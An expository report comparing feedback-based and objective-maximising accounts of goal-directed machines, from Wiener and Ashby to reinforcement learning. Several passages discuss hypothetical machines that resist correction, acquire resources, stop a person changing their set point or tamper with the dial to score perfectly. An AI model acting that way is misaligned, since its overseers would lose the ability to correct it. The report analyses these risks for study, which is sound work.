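# Error correction or a fixed objective: two accounts of goal-directed machines

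## Two accounts of what makes a machine goal-directed

A goal-directed machine is one whose behaviour is easiest to describe by naming a result it tends to bring about, such as a warm room, a hit target or a won game. Scientists and engineers have explained such behaviour in two main ways. The older explanation comes from cybernetics, a field that developed in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The field is named after the Greek word for a steersman, who compares the ship's heading with the intended course and moves the rudder to close the gap. On the *feedback account*, a machine is goal-directed when its current error relative to a goal controls its behaviour. Wiener and two colleagues defined purpose in roughly these terms in 1943. The other explanation is used in economics and artificial intelligence (AI). On the *objective account*, a machine is goal-directed when it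 chooses what scores highest on an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

The choice between the two accounts affects how people diagnose a fault. An engineer who thinks in terms of feedback will check the sensor, the delay before a correction takes effect, and the size of the correction. Someone who thinks in terms of objectives will look for a mistake in the scoring rule, and may worry about what a very capable machine would do to score well.

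Pangaro, in his *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics*, traces the split to different ambitions. AI grew from a wish to make computers smart, and its researchers assumed that a smart machine must know the world as it is. Cyberneticians thought a machine only needed to be coupled to the world closely enough to correct its actions. Pangaro drew that contrast in 1990, when much of AI relied on stored facts and rules. The contrast is less sharp today because current AI's learning methods also depend heavily on feedback.

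### A thermostat in numbers

If a room is at 17 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20, then 20 degrees is the *set point*, the temperature the controller acts to maintain, and the error is 3 degrees. If the heater removes half of the error at each step, the room warms to 18.5 degrees, then to 19.25, then to about 19.6, gradually approaching 20. This is *negative feedback*, in which a machine responds to a measured error by reducing it.

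If someone opens a window, the room loses one degree per step. From 17 degrees, the heater adds 1.5 and the window removes 1, which leaves 17.5. The next steps give 17.75 and 17.88, and the room settles at 18. There the error is 2 degrees, so the heater adds half of that, 1 degree, which is exactly what the window removes. The room gets no warmer because the heater's output depends only on the error. At 20 degrees it would switch off and the room would cool again.

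In their textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008), the engineers Åström and Murray describe this shortfall as the drawback of proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the error. Their remedy is integral control. The machine adds up its past errors and heats in proportion to the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room's temperature settles, it settles at 20.

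A heater could also run without measuring anything. Suppose an installer calculates that, with the windows closed, the heater should add 1.5 degrees, then 0.75, then 0.375 and so on, and puts that sequence on a timer. The timer works in *open loop*, which means it gets no information about results while it acts. The thermostat does get that information, so it works in *closed loop*.

| Step | Thermostat, no loss | Thermostat, window open | Timer, window open |
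|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 17.50 | 17.50 |
| 2 | 19.25 | 17.75 | 17.25 |
| 3 | 19.63 | 17.88 | 16.63 |
| 4 | 19.81 | 17.94 | 15.81 |

The timer and the thermostat produce identical temperatures when the window is shut. When it is open, the thermostat holds the room 2 degrees off target, while the timer lets the room keep cooling, because its schedule depends on what the installer knew about the window. Åström and Murray give a more practical example, in which the same cruise control takes a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds whether the car weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms.

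Feedback can also do harm. If the heater (now able to cool as well) corrected by two and a half times the error instead of half of it, the room would jump from 17 degrees to 24.5, drop to 13.25, and swing more widely at every step. A loop also regulates only what its sensor measures. A thermostat mounted above a lamp keeps the air above the lamp at 20 degrees and leaves the sofa cold. This report uses the control theory term *controlled variable* for the quantity that a system in fact keeps steady against disturbances, whatever its designer intended.

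### Rewards and the standard model

The objective account is most explicit in reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training machines to make sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024) sets out the basic picture in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, an *agent* receives an observation from its environment and selects an action using its *policy*, a rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. A *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards large. Usually a discount factor shrinks later rewards. At 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a quicker route to the same reward scores higher.

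The word "expected" matters because actions have uncertain results. An even chance of 10 points or nothing is worth 5 points on average, so an agent of this kind prefers it to a certain 4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for choosing this way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) restates it as four conditions on preferences. The agent can compare any two prospects. Its preferences never run in a circle. If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is as good to it as B. Mixing the same third prospect into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them. An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if each outcome had a number, its utility, and it were maximising expected utility. Its choices determine these numbers except for the zero point and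 the unit, which can be set freely, as on a temperature scale.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A route planner that finds the shortest path fits this model, as does a reinforcement learner that maximises reward. Russell also includes control theorists, who design controllers to minimise a cost function.

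Russell nevertheless calls the standard model a mistake because, outside a board game or a laboratory, people can hardly ever write down what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote. His example in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is the software that selects posts on social media, typically to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like but also, Russell argues, by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to also acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because interference would lower its score. He proposes instead a machine that is uncertain what people want and keeps learning it from their behaviour while it runs.

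Much of this argument depends on the objective being fixed. Russell worries about a machine that holds one version of its objective, uses it to plan far ahead, and has the power to stop people from changing it. Maximising a score does not by itself prevent anyone from changing it.

### Translating one account into the other

Russell's inclusion of control theory has a mathematical basis, since keeping a room at a set temperature can be expressed as maximising a reward. If r is the set point, the reward at room temperature x can be defined as −(x − r)². When r is 20, the reward is −9 at 17, −2.25 at 18.5, and 0, its maximum, at 20. An agent that maximises this reward will heat the room when it is below r and cool it when it is above.

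The two accounts can match exactly. Suppose that adding u degrees subtracts u² from the reward, and that the agent looks one step ahead. When the error is e, the agent maximises −(e − u)² − u², so the best u is e/2. The thermostat in the worked example does the same, removing half the error at each step. Murphy remarks that control theory describes the same set-up as reinforcement learning in different terms, with "plant" for environment, "controller" for agent, and costs in place of rewards.

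In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) prove a related result about animals, which must keep blood sugar and body temperature near set points but also learn from rewards. They define reward as the reduction in an animal's distance from its set points. Under this definition, a policy maximises the discounted sum of rewards if and only if it minimises the discounted sum of deviations.

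Without discounting, the equivalence fails. A room that warms from 17 degrees to 18.5 and then 19.25 earns rewards of 1.5 and 0.75, a total of 2.25. A room that drops from 17 degrees to 10 and then rises to 19.25 earns −7 and 9.25, which gives the same total. The total depends only on the first and last temperatures, so an animal that went by it would be indifferent between the two paths and could freeze on the second. The translation is sound, but it depends on details, such as discounting, that the phrase "maximises reward" leaves out.

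A maximiser also behaves like a controller whose set point is out of reach. Suppose one machine maximises the temperature, x, and another is a controller set to 1,000 degrees, with reward −(x − 1000)². This reward expands to 2000x − x² − 1,000,000. Dropping the constant and dividing by 2,000 doesn't change which temperatures the controller prefers, and leaves x − x²/2000. If the heater cannot take the room above 35 degrees, the second term never exceeds about 0.6, so the reward is very nearly x. Both machines therefore run the heater at full power for as long as they can.

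Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any fixed rule of behaviour maximises some reward, such as one that gives +1 for doing what the rule dictates and −1 for anything else. A broken thermostat that never switches on is therefore an optimal agent, given a reward for staying off. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the same observation as made by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose example is a creature that only twitches. Some utility function makes its twitching optimal. The essay maintains that arguments for consistent preferences still favour goal-directed behaviour. Even so, saying that something maximises a reward or utility function doesn't explain its behaviour, because the description fits a working thermostat, a broken one and a twitching creature equally well.

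The objective account regains some content if a goal is a ranking of outcomes and not just a pattern of behaviour. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the requirements that goals must meet for this to be true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find that a simple sum of rewards requires one condition beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Roughly, this condition lets an agent optimise each part of a task independently of the others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function cannot represent a goal if some of its outcomes cannot be compared. These requirements restrict which goals rewards can represent, but they do not decide between the two accounts, because −(x − r)² satisfies them easily.

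*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure captures only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who accepts this can still prefer one model of a machine to another because it better predicts the machine's behavior, such as how a thermostat responds when a window opens or someone turns the dial.

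### Three questions to ask of a machine

Holding a level can be described as maximising a score, but it differs from maximising a quantity such as temperature or clicks because the machine can overshoot the best score. A thermostat set to 20 degrees scores best at 20, and heating the room to 21 lowers its score. A machine that maximises temperature or clicks never reaches a point where more would lower its score. If it maximises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, it keeps increasing the proxy even after doing so no longer gives people what they want.

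A machine may receive information about one quantity while it acts but not about another. In Murphy's description, the agent receives observations at every step, whereas the learning algorithm may change the policy on a slower time scale, and may not change it at all once training ends. For example, a robot trained to fetch the newspaper sees the paper and steers towards it, in closed loop. But it may never learn whether it brought the paper its owner wanted, and in that respect it runs in open loop.

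**Who can change the goal?** A resident chooses a thermostat's set point, and may change it after noticing that the room is stuffy. The resident acts as an *outer loop*, a slower and often human process that observes a machine and changes its goal, its training or whether it runs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability both to set goals and to achieve them. By that definition, a thermostat that holds its temperature perfectly does not control the house, because it cannot set its own goal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) finds a similar layering in AI systems trained on human feedback, where a reward function learned from people's judgements governs the policy, and errors in the reward function limit how good the policy can be.

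Russell's objection to the standard model also depends on the outer loop. In his book *Human Compatible*, as quoted in a review by AI and Faith, he allows that the model works if the objective is complete and correct, "or if the machinery can easily be reset". For example, a badly chosen thermostat set point does little damage if anyone in the house can change it.

Whether a machine would leave the dial alone depends on what r stands for in −(x − r)², which the formula does not specify. If r is permanently 20 and the machine can plan ahead, it has a reason to stop the resident from turning the dial down to 18, because it would then lose 4 points at every step. If r is whatever the dial reads, the machine has no reason to prefer 20, but it could earn a perfect score by moving the dial to match the room's temperature. An ordinary thermostat does neither, because it has no model of the resident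 and cannot move the dial.

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) describes alignment as keeping a system's learned objectives consistent with human intent, so *misalignment* is a mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the one people meant it to have. *Corrigibility* means accepting correction, a change of goal or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people making the change. A thermostat is corrigible because it can do so little, but proposals for corrigible AI have to ensure this in far more capable machines.

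## The homing torpedo and Ashby's homeostat

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to aim anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so a gunner has to fire at where the aeroplane will be when the shell arrives. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes their anti-aircraft predictor as a device for forecasting that position from tracking data. Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that it extrapolated from the aircraft's recent path and constrained the forecast using the known limits on an aeroplane's manoeuvres.

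The predictor never worked very well, but the project convinced Wiener and Bigelow that a gun must keep correcting its aim as the plane moves. With the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they extended the idea from guns to animals and people.

### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object through its inputs and outputs and leave its internal structure aside. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. This class is very wide, so they narrow it by a series of divisions.

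"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies it. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because, although it steers, it draws on the energy of the air.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they mean a final condition, one where the object's place or timing comes to have a definite correlation with some other object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they keep the concept of purpose because, they argue, voluntary acts plainly have one. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the result, not which muscles to contract or in what order.

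A target-seeking torpedo passes this test because it turns when the target ship turns. A clock fails the test. Its maker and owner have a purpose, but its hands pass through every position and carry on, so they don't move towards a final condition. A clock that is five minutes slow also stays slow, because nothing in it compares the hands with the correct time. A gun is more like the clock, since it works the same way wherever it points, even though people use it to hit things. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" and deny that the gun is.

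They next ask whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful, but it happens too fast for the snake to correct it by sight, so in control theory terms it runs in open loop. They also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which seems to contradict the snake example. The two are consistent if the snake needs a signal from the frog to start the strike in the right direction, but not during the strike. Similarly, an anti-aircraft crew corrects its aim while tracking the plane but cannot correct the shell's path after firing.

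The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source without predicting its path. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and his co-authors call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, they suggest, because smell gives it information about distance but none about movement over time.

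| Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | Passive | Its energy comes from the throw |
| Clock | Active, not purposeful | It has no final condition |
| Snake's strike | Purposeful, without feedback | It is too fast to correct |
| Amoeba | Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | It follows the source |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | It runs to where the mouse will be |

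Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback. Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect. A torpedo's rudder responds to the present angle between its course and the ship, so the future collision doesn't have to act as a cause. The torpedo's behaviour can therefore be both deterministic and teleological. This original form of the feedback account made purpose scientifically respectable by tying it to a quantity that an engineer can measure.

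### When correction makes the error grow

The 1943 paper also describes how a purposeful machine can fail. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and turns too far. The light now gives it a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side. The swings grow until the machine misses the light.

The thermostat that corrected by two and a half times its error failed in this way. Engineers call this multiple the *gain*. A gain of k turns an error of e into (1 − k)e, so a gain of 2.5 multiplies the error by −1.5 with each correction. An error of 3 degrees becomes −4.5, then 6.75, then about −10.1. With a gain between 1 and 2, the room overshoots by less each time and still settles. At exactly 2, it swings for ever between 3 degrees too cold and 3 degrees too hot, and above 2 the swings grow.

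A late correction can make the temperature swing just as a large one can. Suppose the heater responds to the error from one step ago. With fresh readings, a gain of 1 would bring the room to 20 degrees in a single step. With the old readings, the errors run 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0, 3 and repeat. When the room first reaches 20 degrees, the heater is still acting on the previous step's reading and drives the room on to 23. Any gain above 1 now makes the swings grow, whereas with fresh readings the limit was 2. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described this in terms of frequency. If nothing damps the loop enough, feedback that is negative for slow changes becomes positive for some faster ones, because each correction arrives so late that it adds to the existing error.

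They compare this with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest from this likeness that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The likeness is striking, but it is their only evidence, and two systems can oscillate in the same way for different reasons.

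This failure favours the feedback account. The patient has the right goal and can see the glass, and the thermostat has the right set point and an accurate sensor. Under the reward −(x − r)², the thermostat's scores at gain 2.5 run −9, −20.25, −45.56, which shows that the error is growing but not why. A machine that maximised this reward would never use a gain of 2.5, so on the objective account the thermostat is a bad maximiser. The gain and the delay explain why the thermostat's corrections increase the error, so an engineer can see what to change.

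### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. The same issue carried a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Some of Taylor's objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) concern the definitions. He observes that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, an object that sits still "behaves" whenever things move around it. He adds that the paper defines a goal by means of "correlation", a word it uses once and never defines. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and one of Taylor's examples is the hands of a clock. That example is awkward for Rosenblueth and Wiener because a clock reaches a definite correlation with an event at noon. To exclude the clock, they have to insist that noon is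 not its *final* condition, but Taylor also questions the idea of a final condition.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known answer, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is the example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a mechanism with sense organs and controls is driving. If the two cars swerve in the same way when the man does, an observer who studies behaviour has no ground for calling only one of them purposeful.

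In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he should have offered an account of his own, and he supplied one in terms of desire and belief. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also held that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless machine without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

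The car example gives this last point some support. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet would follow the same path as a murderer until the final few metres. The driver knows his own goal throughout, but an observer has to wait or interfere, for instance by making the man stop to see whether the car brakes. A mechanic could learn the driverless car's goal by opening it and reading the circuit that controls the brakes. The 1943 method excludes looking inside, so it leaves out some of the best evidence about a machine's goal.

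Interfering with a machine rules out many of the goals that an observer could otherwise reasonably assign to it. Someone who thinks a torpedo's goal is to travel north will give up the idea when the target ship turns east and the torpedo follows. It is harder to tell whether the goal is to hit the ship or to reach the loudest noise, because the torpedo would behave the same way in both cases until somebody towed a noisy decoy. The psychologist William Powers later turned this kind of interference into a systematic test for what a system controls. A finite number of trials may still leave several possible goals.

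The definition also includes things that nobody regards as having goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl. The marble returns to the bottom from any side and after every push, which are the usual behavioural signs of goal-directedness. The 1943 paper can exclude the marble as passive because the marble supplies no energy of its own. But a door on a spring stores energy when someone opens it and uses that energy to close. A simple spring also pulls harder the further the door is open, just as a proportional thermostat heats harder the colder the room is.

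Bedau examines several attempts to exclude such cases by requiring more complexity, most of them proposed or inspired by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. One would require two independent restoring forces. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it has two, gravity and magnetism, but seems no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Bedau also rejects the idea that a system has a goal whenever people take an interest in its end state. On that view, an undiscovered organism would have no goals, and a marble would acquire one as soon as somebody cared where it came to rest. An engineer might ignore these arguments because they rest on ordinary judgement, but they show that error-correcting behaviour alone is not enough for what people usually mean by purpose.

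In a related criticism, Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetics describes goals without an agent that has them. On this view, a torpedo has a purpose only because people gave it one, whereas an animal's purposes come from its own way of life. A defender of the feedback account can accept this and still explain how the torpedo reaches the ship. The criticism adds that the feedback loop cannot explain why the torpedo has that goal or who is entitled to change it.

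The 1943 definition of a goal as a correlation with another object or event raises a different difficulty when that object does not exist. If someone fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea, there is no object to correlate with, and no signal comes back to produce an error. Taken literally, the definition makes this torpedo purposeless, although its machinery is the same as that of a torpedo chasing a ship. The same problem arises with people who purposefully searched for lands that never existed.

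The error-correction account handles an impossible goal more easily than an absent one. A thermostat set to 1,000 degrees always has a definite error, even though the room will never get that hot, because it stores its goal as a number. The torpedo depends on a signal from its target, which is missing in an empty sea. The objective account handles this case better, provided that the machine has some model of the world. If searching loses 1 point and finding a ship gains 100, the expected gain from searching is positive whenever the machine's estimate of the chance of finding a ship is above 1 in 100. The estimate can be that high even when there is no ship.

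### Ashby's homeostat

In the examples so far, the machine was connected correctly. If an installer swaps two wires, so that the thermostat cools a cold room, its gain becomes −0.5. An error of 3 then grows to 4.5, then to 6.75, and keeps growing. In 1947 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from this kind of mistake. He called it the homeostat, after homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar steady. Ashby called the quantities that must stay within limits *essential variables*.

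Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes the homeostat as four units, each with a pivoted magnet that carries a wire dipping into a trough of water. When a magnet swings away from its central position, its wire picks up a different voltage, and the unit sends the other three units a current roughly proportional to the swing. This current pushes their magnets. In each connection, one component sets the direction of the push and another sets its strength.

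The magnets and currents form a fast loop. When someone pushes one magnet aside, the others move in response. Depending on the connections, these movements either bring the magnet back to the centre or make the magnets swing out faster and faster.

A slow loop then takes over. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position holds a different setting for the connections. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, it closes a relay, and the unit's switch steps through its positions until the magnet comes back inside the limit. The order of positions is fixed, so the machine is deterministic. The search is random only in that a new setting bears no relation to the fault or to the settings that have already failed.

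A thermostat with a slow loop would work in the same way. Suppose its switch steps through the gains −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, moving to the next whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees in either direction. Starting from an error of 3 degrees, the gain of −0.5 produces errors of 4.5, 6.75 and about 10.1, which trips the switch. The gain of 2.5 then produces an error of −15.2, which trips it again. The gain of 0.5 reduces the error to −7.6, −3.8 and −1.9, so the switch stays there.

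Ashby's demonstrations followed this pattern. In one, he connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet ran away, and the switch moved once, to a setting that happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In a demonstration with three units, he reversed the effect of the second unit on the third. The machine tried new settings until one reversed the effect of the first unit on the second, which cancelled his change.

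The machine also coped with a complication that Ashby thought of only after building it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, searched, and settled on new connections. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new connections depended on it.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot responds to a small roll by increasing it, and keeps increasing it. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but would try other connections once the roll passed its limit. Di Paolo (2006) describes one loop as a response to frequent small pushes and the other as a response to occasional lasting changes in how the system works.

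A machine with this ability has to fail before it learns anything. Its limits must therefore lie well short of real damage, as Ashby recognised for living things. An aeroplane in a steep roll may not have time for four attempts. Ashby thought it an advantage that the designer of such a system has little to specify. He estimated that an ultrastable system with a thousand main variables needs about six specifications, whereas an ordinary linear one needs at least a thousand correct adjustments. But the machine has to find by search what the designer did not supply. If each of 100 parts had an even chance of a suitable setting, and all had to be right at once, the search would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average.

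On the objective account, the homeostat's reward could be 0 inside the limits and −1 outside. That description is accurate, but it leaves out how the machine searches and when it stops. The homeostat keeps the first setting that works and does not search for a better one. Reward learning has a slow loop too, but training tends to keep raising the score after the results are acceptable. Some AI researchers now propose goals closer to Ashby's, with ranges to stay within instead of totals to maximise.

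The homeostat's switches can change how its magnets affect one another, but they cannot change its limits, which the relay's threshold sets at 45 degrees. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* treats the values to which the machine keeps returning as its goal. On that reading, the homeostat can change almost everything about its behaviour except its goal, which only a person can change, by adjusting the machine. Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act too fast for people to correct their purposes concerns this kind of control, in which people set the machine's goal.

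Ashby trained the homeostat without changing its limits. When he moved magnet 1, magnet 2 had to move the opposite way. If it did not, he pushed magnet 3 past its limit, which made the switches step. After two such punishments the machine responded correctly, and it did so again in the next two tests. Ashby treats the trainer as part of the feedback loop, no different in principle from the sheet of glass in an aquarium that trains a pike to stop charging at the minnows on the other side.

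The demonstration worked because the homeostat could not interfere with Ashby's hand. The slow loop keeps any setting that brings the magnets back inside their limits, however it does so. If one of the 390,625 possible settings had jammed Ashby's arm, the machine would have kept it as readily as the one that produced the response he wanted. Correcting errors does not by itself make a machine corrigible, even when the machine has no model of the person correcting it.

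### How much variety a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) later presented the law of requisite variety, which states what any regulator must have to succeed. Variety means the number of different states something can take. The Cybernetics Society quotes his short version of the law, "only variety in R can force down variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D the disturbance.

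The law follows from counting. The table below gives the temperature of a room for each combination of weather and response.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Mild | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Hot | 30 | 25 | 20 |

A machine with all three responses can hold the room at 20 in any weather. A machine that can only heat or do nothing will leave the room at 25 or 30 in hot weather. No temperature appears twice in the same column, so a machine with two responses can produce a given temperature in at most two kinds of weather. Across all three kinds of weather, the room must therefore take at least two temperatures. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

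The proof depends on the assumption about columns. A well-insulated room may stay at 20 in several kinds of weather without any response, and then the regulator needs less variety than the simple count gives. Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee success, since a machine with all three can still cool the room in winter. The law sets only the minimum variety a regulator needs. A regulator below that minimum will fail whatever its goal, sensor or gain, and the only remedies are more responses or fewer disturbances.

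### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby returned to the subject with the engineer Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They aimed to prove that anyone who wants to control something must first model it, and that a brain which regulates its owner's survival must therefore model its surroundings.

In their paper, Conant and Ashby call regulation by error, the basis of the feedback account, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. In their example, a cow's brain can detect a fall in blood temperature and generate heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The cow's nervous system also starts to respond when cold air reaches the skin, before the blood cools, so the error-correcting reflex serves only as a reserve.

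It is still worth keeping error correction in reserve. Suppose a heater senses that a window is open and adds 1 degree per step, the amount the window is expected to remove. If the window actually removes 1.2 degrees, the room cools by 0.2 degrees per step, and a heater that monitors only the window cannot detect this. Acting on causes can in principle keep the error at zero, but only if the regulator has an accurate model of their effects.

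Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcomes keep recurring and zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that among the regulators with the lowest possible entropy, the simplest one responds to each state of the system in a single fixed way. This gives a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses, and they call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system.

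The weather table shows how the proof works. Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely and the machine can only heat or do nothing. It heats in cold weather, giving 20 degrees, and does nothing in hot weather, giving 25. In mild weather it tosses a coin to choose between the two responses. The result is 20 degrees half the time and 25 degrees half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the machine always does nothing in mild weather, the result is 20 degrees two-thirds of the time and the entropy falls to about 0.92 bits. Random choice between responses with different outcomes can always be improved on in this way. If two responses have the same outcome, choosing between them at random gains nothing, and the simplest regulator uses just one.

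Most criticism of the good regulator theorem is that it proves little. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. In the proof, the regulator already receives the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer it. A device that only copied its input would count as a model, and so would one that gave the same response to every input, because that is also a mapping. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and describe these as "unnecessarily complex".

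Entropy is also an odd measure of how good a regulator is. In the example, always heating in mild weather gives 25 degrees two times in three and the same 0.92 bits, although the resident wanted 20. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city where rubbish tends to fill the streets. A regulator that does nothing leaves the streets reliably full of rubbish and counts as good because the entropy is low, while one that fights the rubbish and sometimes fails produces more varied results. Another commenter defends the paper by saying that "regulate" there means "make regular". Wentworth replies to the original complaint that a suitable choice of outcome variable can turn a problem of maximising expected utility into one of minimising entropy. That answers the mathematical objection, but only by building the resident's preferences into the outcome variable, which Conant and Ashby did not do.

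Wentworth also gives a condition under which a regulator does need an internal model. Suppose a machine has to compress data about the weather into a memory before it receives its task, such as drying laundry or saving fuel. Suppose also that the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the data imply about the weather would change the best action in at least one of them. To perform optimally on every task while storing no more than it must, the machine has to store exactly the probabilities of the different weather states given its data. It needs this model because it has to store the information before its task is set. A thermostat has a single task fixed in advance, so this argument does not show that it needs a model.

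Wentworth was not sure whether the simpler result, about a regulator with imperfect knowledge, would still hold if success meant low entropy instead of high expected utility. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version that holds when success means low entropy.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the requirement of simplicity. An observer first chooses a "good set" of conditions, for example that the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The machine counts as a good regulator if there is a collection of good joint states of machine and room that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about which states of its environment are possible, and changes in the internal states as consistent updates of those beliefs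 in response to sensor input.

This theorem covers every good regulator because its requirements are so weak. The beliefs may be trivial, ruling out nothing, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. The observer supplies both the goal and the beliefs, and another observer could supply different ones, although the machine's dynamics limit which interpretations work. Virgo and colleagues thus keep the 1943 phrase "may be interpreted" and give it an exact meaning.

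The weakness of these theorems matters for judging whether a machine will resist correction. However well a machine holds a room at 20 degrees, that is no evidence that it has the model of the resident it would need to stop them from turning the dial.

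## Wiener's bottle factory

People who notice that a thermostat or a homeostat has the wrong goal can change it. By 1960 Norbert Wiener doubted that they would always notice in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, he argued that even a machine less intelligent than its owners may act so fast that they understand what it did only after it has finished. He was disputing the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and the assumption, which he said often goes with it, that people can step in at any moment and change what the machine does.

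### The checkers program and the war machine

Wiener's main example of a learning machine was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program used a score to estimate how good each move was and played the highest-scoring one. Von Neumann's theory of games would instead require working out every line of play to the end of the game, which Wiener thought impossible in a game as complicated as checkers.

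In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book he finished in 1963, Wiener describes how such a score might combine command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose the weights are 9, 4 and 4. A move that gains one unit of command scores 9, while a move that gains one unit of mobility and two pieces scores 12, so the program plays the second. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the same moves score 10 and 7, so it plays the first.

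A player with fixed weights falls for the same trick every time. Samuel's program also reviewed past games and adjusted its weights to favour positions that occurred mostly in games it had won. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, identifies this method as what people now call reinforcement learning. According to Wiener's article, such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that Samuel could easily have defeated his program if he had foreseen all its habits.

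With some instruction and practice, Samuel started to win again. He had time to learn because losing a game of checkers does very little harm, and the loser can study what happened and play another.

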